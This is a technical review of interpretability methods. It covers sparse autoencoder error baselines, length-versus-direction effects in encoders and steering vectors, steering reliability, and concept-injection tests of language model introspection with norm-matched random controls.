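A probe can only detect a property that a researcher has already thought of and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers then infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. But an SAE learns from raw activations, so long activations and high-variance directions can shape its dictionary whether or not they affect the model's output.

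Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the encoder and decoder as

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …),

where dᵢ is the decoder column of feature i. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalizes using many or strong features.

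Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of f for each token, a rule called TopK. BatchTopK keeps the kN largest entries across a batch of N tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. The average number of active features per token is called L0.

An activation's length affects both the encoder and the loss. Doubling an activation doubles its dot product with every row of W_enc. Because the loss squares the error, the same relative error adds 100 times as much to the loss when the activation is ten times longer.

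### Errors that looked pathological

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in the smallest GPT-2 model with their SAE reconstructions and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence. For comparison, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the reconstruction was. Across 2 million tokens, reconstructions in the residual stream changed predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

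SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, so Gurnee checked whether length explained why they damage predictions more than random points do. Giving an activation the length of its reconstruction while keeping its direction had almost no effect on predictions, as one would expect if normalization removes length. The extra damage also remained when Gurnee changed the activation at only one token, so it did not come from errors building up across the text. The damage varied a lot between tokens, with some reconstructions doing about as much as a typical random point and others far more.

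Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful to the model. But Gurnee also listed a bad baseline among the possible explanations, and one commenter guessed that noise of equal length was "not a fair comparison, for some reason". Another thought the result might even favour SAEs, because if an SAE has found the directions the model uses, its errors will fall along those directions and do more damage than noise that mostly misses them.

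### Why isotropic noise is too gentle

Gurnee's noise was isotropic, meaning that it pointed in all directions with equal probability. GPT-2's activations vary mostly along a few directions, and later layers probably respond little to directions in which their inputs hardly ever differ. For a small change e, the KL divergence is roughly

eᵀ H e,

where the matrix H describes how sensitive the model is to each direction. Isotropic noise of length ε in d dimensions gives an average of ε² tr(H) / d, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the plain average of the sensitivity over all directions. Noise with the covariance C of real activations gives about ε² tr(HC) / tr(C), which weights each direction by its variance.

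Suppose a model responds equally to 200 of its 768 directions and not at all to the rest. Isotropic noise has 26% of its squared length in those 200 directions. Noise confined to them therefore causes 3.8 times the KL divergence of isotropic noise of the same length, which is within the range Gurnee measured.

Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reproduced Gurnee's gap with isotropic noise and also tested two fairer baselines. The first was the difference between two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, scaled to the required length. The second used the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. With either baseline, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6 the two divergences were nearly equal for SAEs with a wide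 range of L0, but the match varied considerably between layers, and the paper does not explain why. Most of the "pathology" therefore came from using isotropic noise as the comparison.

### What goes wrong when the baseline subtracts the original

An earlier attempt had already used the covariance of real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, noticed that isotropic directions had unusually little effect and avoided them. But they moved each activation x towards a random activation r. After a fraction t of the way, the result is

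(1 − t) x + t r,

so the change removes part of the original as well as adding something new. This turns the activation further. If x and r both have length 60 and are perpendicular, moving 40 units towards r turns x by 42 degrees, while adding 40 units at right angles turns it by only 34.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that directions containing the negative of the original activation changed predictions more than directions without it. This undermined the earlier report's finding that moving towards another real activation affects the model sooner than moving towards a random one. The difference almost vanished when neither direction contained the original activation. Heimersheim later added a note to the report expressing less confidence in the result.

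The improved baseline may still be slightly too mild for comparison with SAE errors, because an SAE leaves out part of the original activation. If x̂ is the best reconstruction that the selected features allow, the error x̂ − x is perpendicular to x̂, and its cosine similarity with −x is ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, with all vectors centred. For a reconstruction that misses 16% of the squared length, this cosine is 0.4. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that about half of the error vector can be predicted linearly from the activation. SAE errors would probably look even more ordinary against a baseline that subtracted a comparable share of the original.

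### Are SAE features unusually influential?

Isotropic noise was also used as a control in an argument for SAEs. In Anthropic's update, Jack Lindsey trained an SAE on a four-layer transformer, then zeroed or doubled its active features. These changes raised the model's loss more than control changes of the same length did, and Lindsey called the features "high-leverage 'levers'" on the output. Lindsey warned that random directions were a weak control, since SAE features probably lie in the dimensions that matter most, and also tried stronger controls.

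Lee and Heimersheim tested this in GPT-2 by adding features that were not active in the text. Every type of SAE they tried had features with more effect than isotropic noise. Results against the covariance-matched baseline varied by SAE. Features from SAEs with a low L0 had the most effect, while those from some other SAEs had less effect than the baseline. This may be because an SAE with few active features has to capture more variance with each one, which pulls the features towards high-variance directions. Their effect would then partly reflect the same anisotropy that made isotropic noise look harmless.

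Lee and Heimersheim also tried SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions. These SAEs did not find more influential features, though one might expect them to. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these features are spread more evenly over directions, so more of them point in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

### Can features be added up to make an activation?

A stricter test is whether the model responds to a sum of SAE features as it does to a real activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved real activations in an early layer towards several kinds of target in 100 equal steps. They recorded the step at which the last layer's activation changed fastest. The distance in the table is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means a target had the same effect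 as a real activation.

| Target | Average step | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation from another text | 41.1 | 0 |
| Random vector with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| Features active about as often as the original ones | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Features that also match the angles between the original ones | 43.5 | 0.11 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that an activation is more than a "bag" of features, because it also matters which features occur together and at what angles. However, all their perturbations subtract the original activation, which is the problem Lee and Heimersheim identified. In addition, the targets with matching angles were closer to the starting point, and their advantage over the simpler feature mixtures shrank when Giglemiani and colleagues adjusted the step size for distance.

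Their other experiment started from the synthetic activations. Real activations sit on a plateau, where small changes hardly affect the output. The plateaus were less pronounced for both kinds of feature mixture and for random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Matching the covariance may therefore be enough for choosing a direction of change, but neither matching the covariance nor adding up SAE features produces a realistic activation.

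### Do long tokens capture the features?

Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that the encoder's dot product is itself a mistake. A long activation can score higher on a feature than a shorter one that matches it better, and BatchTopK keeps only the highest scores across a batch. Naihin and Stambler argue that content features then get too little training and that features responding to length replace them. But the model's next layer doesn't receive that length, because it normalizes its input.

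They replace the score with

e^b ‖x‖^a cos θ + bias,

where θ is the angle between the activation and the feature's encoder row, x is measured from the decoder's bias, and the SAE learns a and b along with its other parameters. With a = 0 the score depends only on the angle, and with a = 1 it is a dot product again. In Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, they trained SAEs at layer 18 with 65,536 features, an average of 80 active per token, and 500 million tokens of text. Single-feature accuracy is how well the best single feature predicts a label, averaged over eight datasets.

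| Encoder | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy | Learned exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.770 | 0.667 | None |
| Cosine, one exponent for all features | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.258 |
| Cosine, one exponent per feature | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.076 on average |

The cosine encoders reconstructed activations equally well and gained 14 to 15 percentage points in accuracy, and this held over three training runs. With the shared exponent of 0.26, doubling an activation's length raises its score by only 20%. Some dependence on length seems necessary, because the decoder must reproduce the activation at full size. In an early test with plain cosine and no adjustable scale, 97% of the features were never active.

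The exponent a started at zero and rose during training, although Naihin and Stambler say that training drives it towards zero. At layer 27, its average was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. No feature's exponent exceeded 0.5, so the SAEs never came close to using a dot product (a = 1). Training would have to start at a = 1 to show whether SAEs move away from the dot product, and Naihin and Stambler list other starting values as future work.

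### What swapping directions and lengths measures

To show that the model itself ignores length, researchers took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts. In each pair, they replaced either the direction or the length of one token's activation with the other's. At layer 18, swapping directions changed predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence. Across three layers, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560.

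These ratios depend heavily on how much the tokens differ. For example, if two perpendicular activations have lengths 190 and 210, giving the first one the second's length moves it by 20, but giving it the second's direction moves it by 269. If KL divergence grew with the square of the distance, the direction swap would have about 180 times the effect, even in a model equally sensitive to both kinds of change. This comparison is rough because the square law is accurate only for small changes, but it shows that most of the ratio of 219 could come from tokens having similar lengths.

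Naihin and Stambler also tested larger changes of length. They multiplied an activation's length by factors between 0.5 and 5, and compared the effect with that of giving it a random direction. The random direction had 3.5 times the effect at layer 18, and 2.2 and 11.6 times the effect at the other two layers. Elsewhere they report that patching direction had about ten times the effect of patching the norm at layer 18. Direction matters more, as normalization and Gurnee's near-zero result for length both imply, but 219 is not a general measure of how much more.

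### How can reconstruction match overall and collapse on a quarter of tokens?

Naihin and Stambler sorted tokens by the length of their activation vectors and scored the SAEs on each quarter separately. On the three shorter quarters, the dot-product and cosine SAEs explained similar shares of the variance. On the longest quarter, the dot-product SAE scored −184, where 0 is the score for always predicting the mean, and its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. The cosine SAEs scored 0.33 and 0.25. A reference SAE that another team had trained with the same recipe scored −136, so the failure is not specific to one training run.

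Naihin and Stambler say the overall scores can still agree at 0.77 because the variance within the longest quarter is small compared with the total. But it would have to be implausibly small. A score of −184 means a squared error of about 185 times the quarter's own variance V₄, which adds at least 46 V₄ to the average error over all tokens. An overall score of 0.77 allows an average error of only 0.23 times the total variance, so the total variance would have to be at least 200 V₄. The total variance cannot exceed the mean squared length of the longest quarter, so V₄ would be at most 1/200 of that mean squared length, and a quarter of all tokens would need to have almost identical activations.

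More likely, the two scores cover different tokens or weight them differently, and the collapse comes from a few tokens with massive activations. The features found only in the dot-product SAE are further evidence for this. Naihin and Stambler give the mean norm of these features' activations as 9,689, or 48 times the average token's. If this refers to the tokens on which the features are active, those tokens can make up at most 1/48 of the text, or about 2%, because a larger group would raise the average. The "longest quarter" would then consist mostly of ordinary tokens binned with a few enormous ones.

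Such tokens can dominate a score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes SAEs trained only on activations up to ten times the median length. On tokens within that cutoff, the unexplained share of the variance was 0.09 in GPT-2 and 0.17 in Gemma-2-2B. On all tokens, it was 3.5 and 6.4, so the same SAEs did far worse than a constant guess.

### Missing features or misleading scores?

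Naihin and Stambler attribute 87% of the gain in accuracy to features that the dot-product SAE never learned. They matched features between the two SAEs if they pointed in similar directions and were active on the same tokens. Of the dot-product SAE's 64,450 active features, 55,789 had no match, and 86% of those features' activations were on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When Naihin and Stambler used only matched features from both SAEs, the gap in accuracy shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0.

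Another of their experiments contradicts this explanation. They trained two SAEs on 50 million tokens, then swapped the scoring rules without changing any weights.

| Trained with | Scored with | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Dot product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Dot product | Cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine | Dot product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

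Accuracy depended almost entirely on the scoring rule, so the dot-product SAE must have learned directions that predict the labels nearly as well. But its scores also reflected the activation's length, which made a threshold separate the classes less cleanly. Swapping the scoring rule is not a practical shortcut, because the decoder no longer fits the scores and reconstruction gets worse.

Competition between tokens does not seem to be the main cause either. If each token keeps its own k strongest features and the encoder rows have length 1, the length of a token's vector multiplies all its scores equally, so a dot product and a cosine with the same weights would select the same features, apart from the effect of the biases. Yet in a version of this set-up that ranks scores by absolute value, the cosine SAE reached 0.827 and the dot-product SAE 0.668.

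The count of unmatched features is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights still learn partly different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, judged by direction alone. Comparing two dot-product SAEs from different runs would show how many of the 55,789 features are missing for this reason. The cosine SAE's unmatched features also favoured long tokens, with 57% of their activations in the longest quarter, so a preference for long tokens is not enough to show that a feature detects length.

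Individual features were about equally easy to understand in the dot-product and cosine SAEs. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then tried to predict where the feature would be active. It succeeded for 20.1% of the dot-product features and for 21.3% and 19.2% of the features in the two cosine SAEs. These similar rates are weak evidence about feature quality, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights often get scores similar to those of SAEs trained on ordinary trained networks.

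The best evidence that the choice of encoder matters beyond probing comes from removing features. When Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 features most useful for predicting a concept, the intended effect on the output was similar for both SAEs (0.44 for dot product and 0.37 for cosine), but the side effects were larger for dot product (0.30) than for cosine (0.017). However, removing features that take very large values on tokens with long activation vectors also changes the activation more, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

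### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

Accuracy rose most on telling languages apart, from 0.644 to 0.992, and on recognizing programming languages, from 0.515 to 0.813. Without these two datasets, the average gain was 9 points. Accuracy fell only on sentiment, from 0.915 with the dot product to 0.880 with the cosine SAE that has an exponent per feature. Naihin and Stambler suggest that length carries information about sentiment, but the cosine SAE with a shared exponent scored 0.924, so the drop may be due more to the per-feature variant. Length alone also predicted sentiment poorly in the probing experiments from the previous section.

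In Gemma-2-2B the gain was only 3.4 points. In deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B, which use LayerNorm, the advantage did not hold. Naihin and Stambler also tested in these models whether a feature's cosine or its dot product better predicts the effect of removing it. In Pythia-2.8B, cosine was the better predictor for all features at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. LayerNorm's output, like RMSNorm's, does not depend on the activation's overall length, so their proposed explanation, that LayerNorm's mean subtraction preserves information about length that RMSNorm erases, can't be right. The cause remains unknown, and most of the runs on these models used only 5 million tokens.

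The evidence for the gain comes from Naihin and Stambler's own experiments, and the absolute scores vary more across those experiments than across the three main runs. They report accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different experiments for what appears to be the same dot-product SAE at layer 18, trained on 50 million tokens. Cosine scored 7 to 12 points higher each time, so it is more certain that cosine improves accuracy than by how much.

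### What researchers do about long tokens

There is no standard way to treat length. Anthropic multiplied all the vectors in a dataset by one constant, chosen to make their average norm √d. This lets the same penalty λ work for models of different sizes, but a token whose vector was 48 times longer than average still has a vector 48 times longer than average.

Some researchers exclude the most obvious massive activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) drops the first position of every sequence and computes the mean and scale from a separate sample of about a million activations. Dropping first tokens does not remove massive activations on full stops or line breaks, but a cutoff based on norm would.

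*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardizes every coordinate, which deals with outlier dimensions and can also shrink massive activations. If one token in 1,000 has an enormous value in some coordinate and the rest have values near zero, that value becomes about 32 after standardization. This is about half the typical norm of 64 for a standardized activation with 4,096 coordinates. Standardization only shrinks massive activations this way if the sample used to compute the standard deviations contains such tokens.

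The most direct remedy is to give every activation the same length before encoding and restore its original length after decoding, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does. Naihin and Stambler tested a similar method that also fixes the encoder rows at length 1. It reached an accuracy of 0.783 in a single run and achieved about four fifths of the best cosine SAE's gain without a learned exponent. They did not report the accuracy of an ordinary encoder with rescaled inputs, so it is unclear how much of their improvement this simpler, common step could provide.

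## When a vector is added to an activation, what does the work?

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes what the network computes, whereas rescaling an activation before a sparse autoencoder encodes it affects only the analysis. Steering can be used, for example, to make a network's text more positive or its answers more truthful. Whether it works depends on the vector's length, its direction, and the lengths of the activations it is added to. The usual way of setting the steering strength does not separate these three factors.

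### One coefficient changes two things

The standard method replaces each activation x with

y = x + αs,

where s is the steering direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. If x has length r and cosine c with s, then

‖y‖ = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

cos(y, s) = (rc + α) / ‖y‖.

Raising α therefore changes both the angle and the length, by amounts that depend on r. Suppose α is 50 and the activation starts at right angles to s. If the activation's norm is 100, its cosine with s rises to 0.45 and it becomes 12% longer. If its norm is 20, the cosine rises to 0.93 and it becomes 2.7 times as long. The same coefficient changes the first activation moderately but nearly replaces the content of the second.

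Differences of this size occur within a single prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva, who found almost no information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity when they probed activation length, also compared activation lengths across all prompt tokens at three quarters of each model's depth. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 4.8 times the mean, largely because the first tokens have such long activations.

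### Separating angle from length

To find out which change causes which effect, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods that use the same direction s. In the table, γ is a target cosine with s, v is the direction of the part of x perpendicular to s, and β is a scaling factor.

| Method | Steered activation | Keeps the length | Same final cosine for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | x + αs | No | No |
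| Renormalized | x + αs, scaled back to length r | Yes | No |
| Angle-matched | x + αs, with a separate α for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical | r (γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | x turned towards s by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical | βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

The angle-matched method solves the cosine formula for α, which gives

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

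For a perpendicular activation and a target of γ = 0.7, α is 0.98r, so a token of norm 100 receives a vector of length 98 and a token of norm 20 receives one of length 19.6. The angle-matched and spherical methods give each activation the same final direction, so any difference between their results comes from length. Angle matching makes a perpendicular activation 1/√(1 − γ²) times as long, an increase of 5% at γ = 0.3 and 40% at γ = 0.7.

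The experiments covered the same seven models and four datasets as the probes. For each model and dataset, s was the direction of the difference of means over 256 pairs of examples, and the intervention applied to every token at one layer. Each dataset had its own measure of success, such as the share of continuations with positive sentiment. Aparin and Gaintseva measured damage as the ratio of the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text to the unsteered model's.

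The next table compares spherical steering with a version that makes the activation 20% longer (β = 1.2). The gain is the average improvement, in percentage points, on the datasets' own measures.

| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, length kept | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Gain, length kept | Gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
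| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The intended effect depends mainly on angle. The extra length changed the gain by less than 1.5 points at every target. It affected fluency much more at high strength, where it lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. A scaling factor of 1.2, the largest of the four tested (0.9 to 1.2), gave the lowest perplexity at γ = 0.7 in all 70 runs. Making the activation 10% shorter raised the ratio to 262.5.

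However, a model whose perplexity has risen 83-fold is still useless, and its gain is smaller than at a target of 0.3. At 0.3, steering already achieves most of its effect, and length barely affects perplexity. Strict norm preservation is therefore harmful mainly at strengths nobody would choose.

### Why does length matter if the next layer removes it?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm limits how much it can represent. If the concept takes up much of a fixed length, less is left for everything else the model needs, and a longer activation would leave more room. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because the next layer normalizes its input and so receives the same vector for every value of β.

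The difference arises when later layers add their outputs to the stream. If u is the sum of those outputs, then

βy + u = β (y + u/β),

and normalization removes the outer β. Making every activation 20% longer is therefore equivalent to making every later layer's contribution 17% smaller. Spherical steering at γ = 0.7 shrinks the original content of a perpendicular activation to 71% of its length, while later layers go on writing vectors of roughly the usual size. Extra length restores some of the balance between the two. It could also help simply by weakening the outputs of layers that have received unusual inputs.

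Another of their comparisons fits less well, because renormalizing after ordinary addition also removes the added length but hardly changed perplexity at any strength. Tokens with very long activations may explain this. When the first token has a massive activation, adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction or length, so renormalization has little to undo. Methods with a target angle turn that activation as far as any other, and can disturb the attention sink that depends on its direction. Fixed rotation also turns long activations, and at high strength it caused much higher perplexity than renormalized addition, even though both preserve length. Repeating the comparison with the first token unsteered would test this explanation.

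Papers from 2025 and 2026 proposed norm-preserving rotation on the grounds, as Aparin and Gaintseva summarize them, that concepts lie in direction and that keeping the original length protects the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes support the first claim. The second holds at moderate strengths, where preserving length does no harm, but not at high ones. Rotation also has a practical advantage that does not depend on preserving length. A given angle is the same change in direction in every model, whereas the additive strength needed to reach a given cosine varied widely between models, and Gemma required a much wider search than the others.

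### When the examples disagree

Even with a well-chosen strength, some steering vectors work poorly because the direction itself is unreliable. The usual steering vector is a difference of means, which for n pairs of examples equals the average of the differences d₁, d₂, … within each pair. If all the differences have length ℓ and the average cosine between two of them is ρ, the average vector m satisfies

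‖m‖² = ℓ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 250 pairs and ρ = 0.64, the average is 0.80 times as long as a single difference. With ρ = 0.04, it is only 0.21 times as long, because the differences mostly cancel out. This ratio, ‖m‖/ℓ, is also the average cosine between the differences and their mean, so under these assumptions the relative length of a steering vector measures how closely its examples agree.

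Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this agreement predicts success. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personality, political attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviour. They measured the logit of the answer that matches the target behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average, but lowered it for about a third of the questions. The share of questions where it fell ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

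Datasets whose differences agreed more in direction showed larger effects and fewer reversals. The larger effects may be partly due to length, since most of the experiments added each vector at its natural length, and datasets with high agreement produce longer vectors. The reversals are better evidence about direction. For small changes, halving a vector halves its effect but does not change the sign, so being short should not by itself make a vector push answers the wrong way.

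Braun and colleagues found a related predictor by projecting the activations onto the line through the two class averages. Steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples formed separate clusters along this line than when they overlapped. The two predictors were correlated, as expected if both reflect how well a single direction captures the behaviour.

Low agreement between finished steering vectors is less informative. Vectors made from the same dataset with seven prompt formats had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they performed similarly. This is possible if the model responds only to a component they share. For example, if two vectors of length 1 each have a cosine of 0.26 with the effective direction, and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the vectors is only about 0.07, but they have the same effect.

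Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, online 2026), reports the same two predictors and concludes that a single fixed vector is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. The thesis uses the same model and the same 36 datasets, so it isn't an independent replication. Measuring agreement before steering takes little compute, but separate tests are needed to find out whether it predicts success in other models or in free text.

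### Can a model report that someone has added a vector?

Researchers also use steering to study introspection, in the narrow sense of a model reporting correctly on its own internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced a test called concept injection. To obtain a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one, while adding the vector at a chosen layer.

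A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and affirmed an injection before mentioning that concept. Without the last condition, a trial could count as a success even if the vector only made the model write "dust" and the model then inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

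A rival explanation is that the model reacts to the size of the disturbance. Adding a long vector makes an activation unusual whatever the vector represents, and a network could have a general response to unusual activations. The standard check is a norm-matched control, a random vector of the same length. With Lindsey's random vectors, the model reported nothing until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main test. At that length, it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials.

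The length of an injected concept vector does not predict how often a model detects it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and their rank correlation with vector length was only −0.15. Controlling for one direction that predicts detection changed the correlation to +0.16. But this is a limited test of length, because the standard deviation of the lengths was only about a fifth of their mean.

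### The norm-matched controls of 2026

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed the procedure so that the model had no ongoing disturbance to react to. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. Any effect had to pass through the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens. With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. When the prompt also explained how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%.

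The control replaced each concept vector with a random vector of the same length at every layer. Averaged over 16 versions of the prompt, nine concepts and ten repetitions, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. One version of the prompt was an exception, with random vectors raising the probability by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1.

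In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could tell where a vector had been added. Their prompt listed ten tokens, and they added a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the token's number or "none". The table gives the results with the labels 0 to 9.

| Model | Concept vector, right token named | Random vector, right token named | Random vector, any token named | No vector, any token named |
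|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

The models named a token no more often with a random vector than with no vector. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected, not just to the presence of an injection.

The comparison favours the concept vectors, though. Zou and colleagues searched the vocabulary for concepts that the model located well, kept the best 300, and chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors. They did not select the random vectors. The table therefore compares unusually effective concepts with average random directions. Their vectors were also three to six times as long as the activations they were added to. After the addition, an activation that was perpendicular to such a vector has a cosine of 0.95 to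 0.99 with it, so very little of the original direction remains.

Differences among the concepts are a stronger argument against a pure size effect. Zou and colleagues gave all their concept vectors the same length relative to the activation, but the model located some concepts far better than others. They trace this to a small group of attention heads that influence whether the model reports a position at all. For concepts that the model located well, the changes in keys and values aligned more closely with the directions those heads respond to.

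### A model that does locate random vectors

Results from another model suggest the opposite. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 32B before any post-training. They added a vector to the model's activations at the words of one of nine numbered sentences, then asked the model which sentence had been altered. Half of the trials used concept vectors and half used random ones, all four times as long as a typical activation. When the vector was added at layer 6, the model chose the right sentence in 42.8% of concept trials and 32.6% of random ones, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing.

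With the injection at layer 0, the model located the vector correctly in 89.6% of all trials. Rubin and colleagues don't report separate figures for concept and random vectors in this setting, but even if the model had located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones to reach that average. So a vector did not have to represent a concept for this model to locate it easily.

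The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. OLMo had to choose one of nine sentences, while the models in the study by Zou and colleagues could answer "none". A random vector may make a model more likely to pick the right position without making it report a change. The results from Zou and colleagues hint at this. When Qwen and LLaMA did name a token after a random injection, they were right about a quarter of the time. Chance would be a tenth, since the vector appeared equally often at every position. Gemma showed no such effect.

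Zou and colleagues' study of attention heads also separates the two steps. One group of heads influences whether the model names a position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it names. When they reset the first group to its values from a run without an injection, the model rarely reported a position, even if the later heads still carried information about the location.

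Such a trace does not require anything that could count as introspection. Rubin and colleagues built networks with random weights, added a random vector to the activations of one sentence in a list of nine, and trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from activations after the list. At the highest injection strength, the probe was right in 31.5% of cases directly after the list and 21.5% after 256 more tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. A probe given only the activations' lengths stayed near chance, so the injection had evidently changed mainly the directions of later activations rather than their lengths.

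In the trained model, a probe could detect location long before the model could answer questions about it correctly. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe on the 32-billion-parameter model reached 98.3%, while the model's answers were at chance. Answering correctly may therefore require little more than learning to use a signal that the architecture already supplies.

### A general push towards "yes"

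Another problem with yes-or-no questions is that a steering vector, random or not, can make "yes" more likely whatever the question. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about an injected thought and, under the same injection, asked it questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. For both kinds of question, they measured how much the injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no".

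Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the increases for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of only −0.006 logits. In this model, the vector's apparent success on the injection question came entirely from a general shift towards "yes".

Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with a clear answer. But controls that measure answers or probabilities are weaker than one that measures logits. A rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 logits. The same shift would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%, which would look like no effect.

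A uniform push toward "yes" would change the probability more on questions without a clear answer. A shift of 4.4 logits, for example, would raise a probability of 50% to 99%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, for which the average probability of "yes" was about 50%, and found a change of at most 8 percentage points. This is evidence against a uniform push of the required size, unless the 50% average comes from a mix of firm yeses and firm noes. Questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than the injection question.

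In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found that an injected vector suppresses certain features in the later MLPs that promote "no" by default. This mechanism differs from a push towards "yes". Restoring 200 of these features to the values they have without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Changing the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no measurable effect.

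Hahami and colleagues avoid this problem by asking models to compare sentences, since a bias towards "yes" cannot favour one sentence over another. At the best layer and strength, Llama-3.1-8B identified which of five sentences contained the vector in about 88% of trials. They also added the same vector to two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. The largest Gemma model they tested was right in about 95% of trials at its best setting, against 50% for guessing. Only the size of the vector differed, so models can evidently respond to size, at least for some directions. But the strength comparison cannot rule out a detector of large disturbances, because it directly tests for one.

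### Is a random vector of equal length a strong enough control?

Pearson-Vogel, Zou, Rubin and their colleagues used isotropic random vectors in their controls. The comparisons with sparse autoencoder errors showed that such noise affects a model less than realistic changes of the same length.

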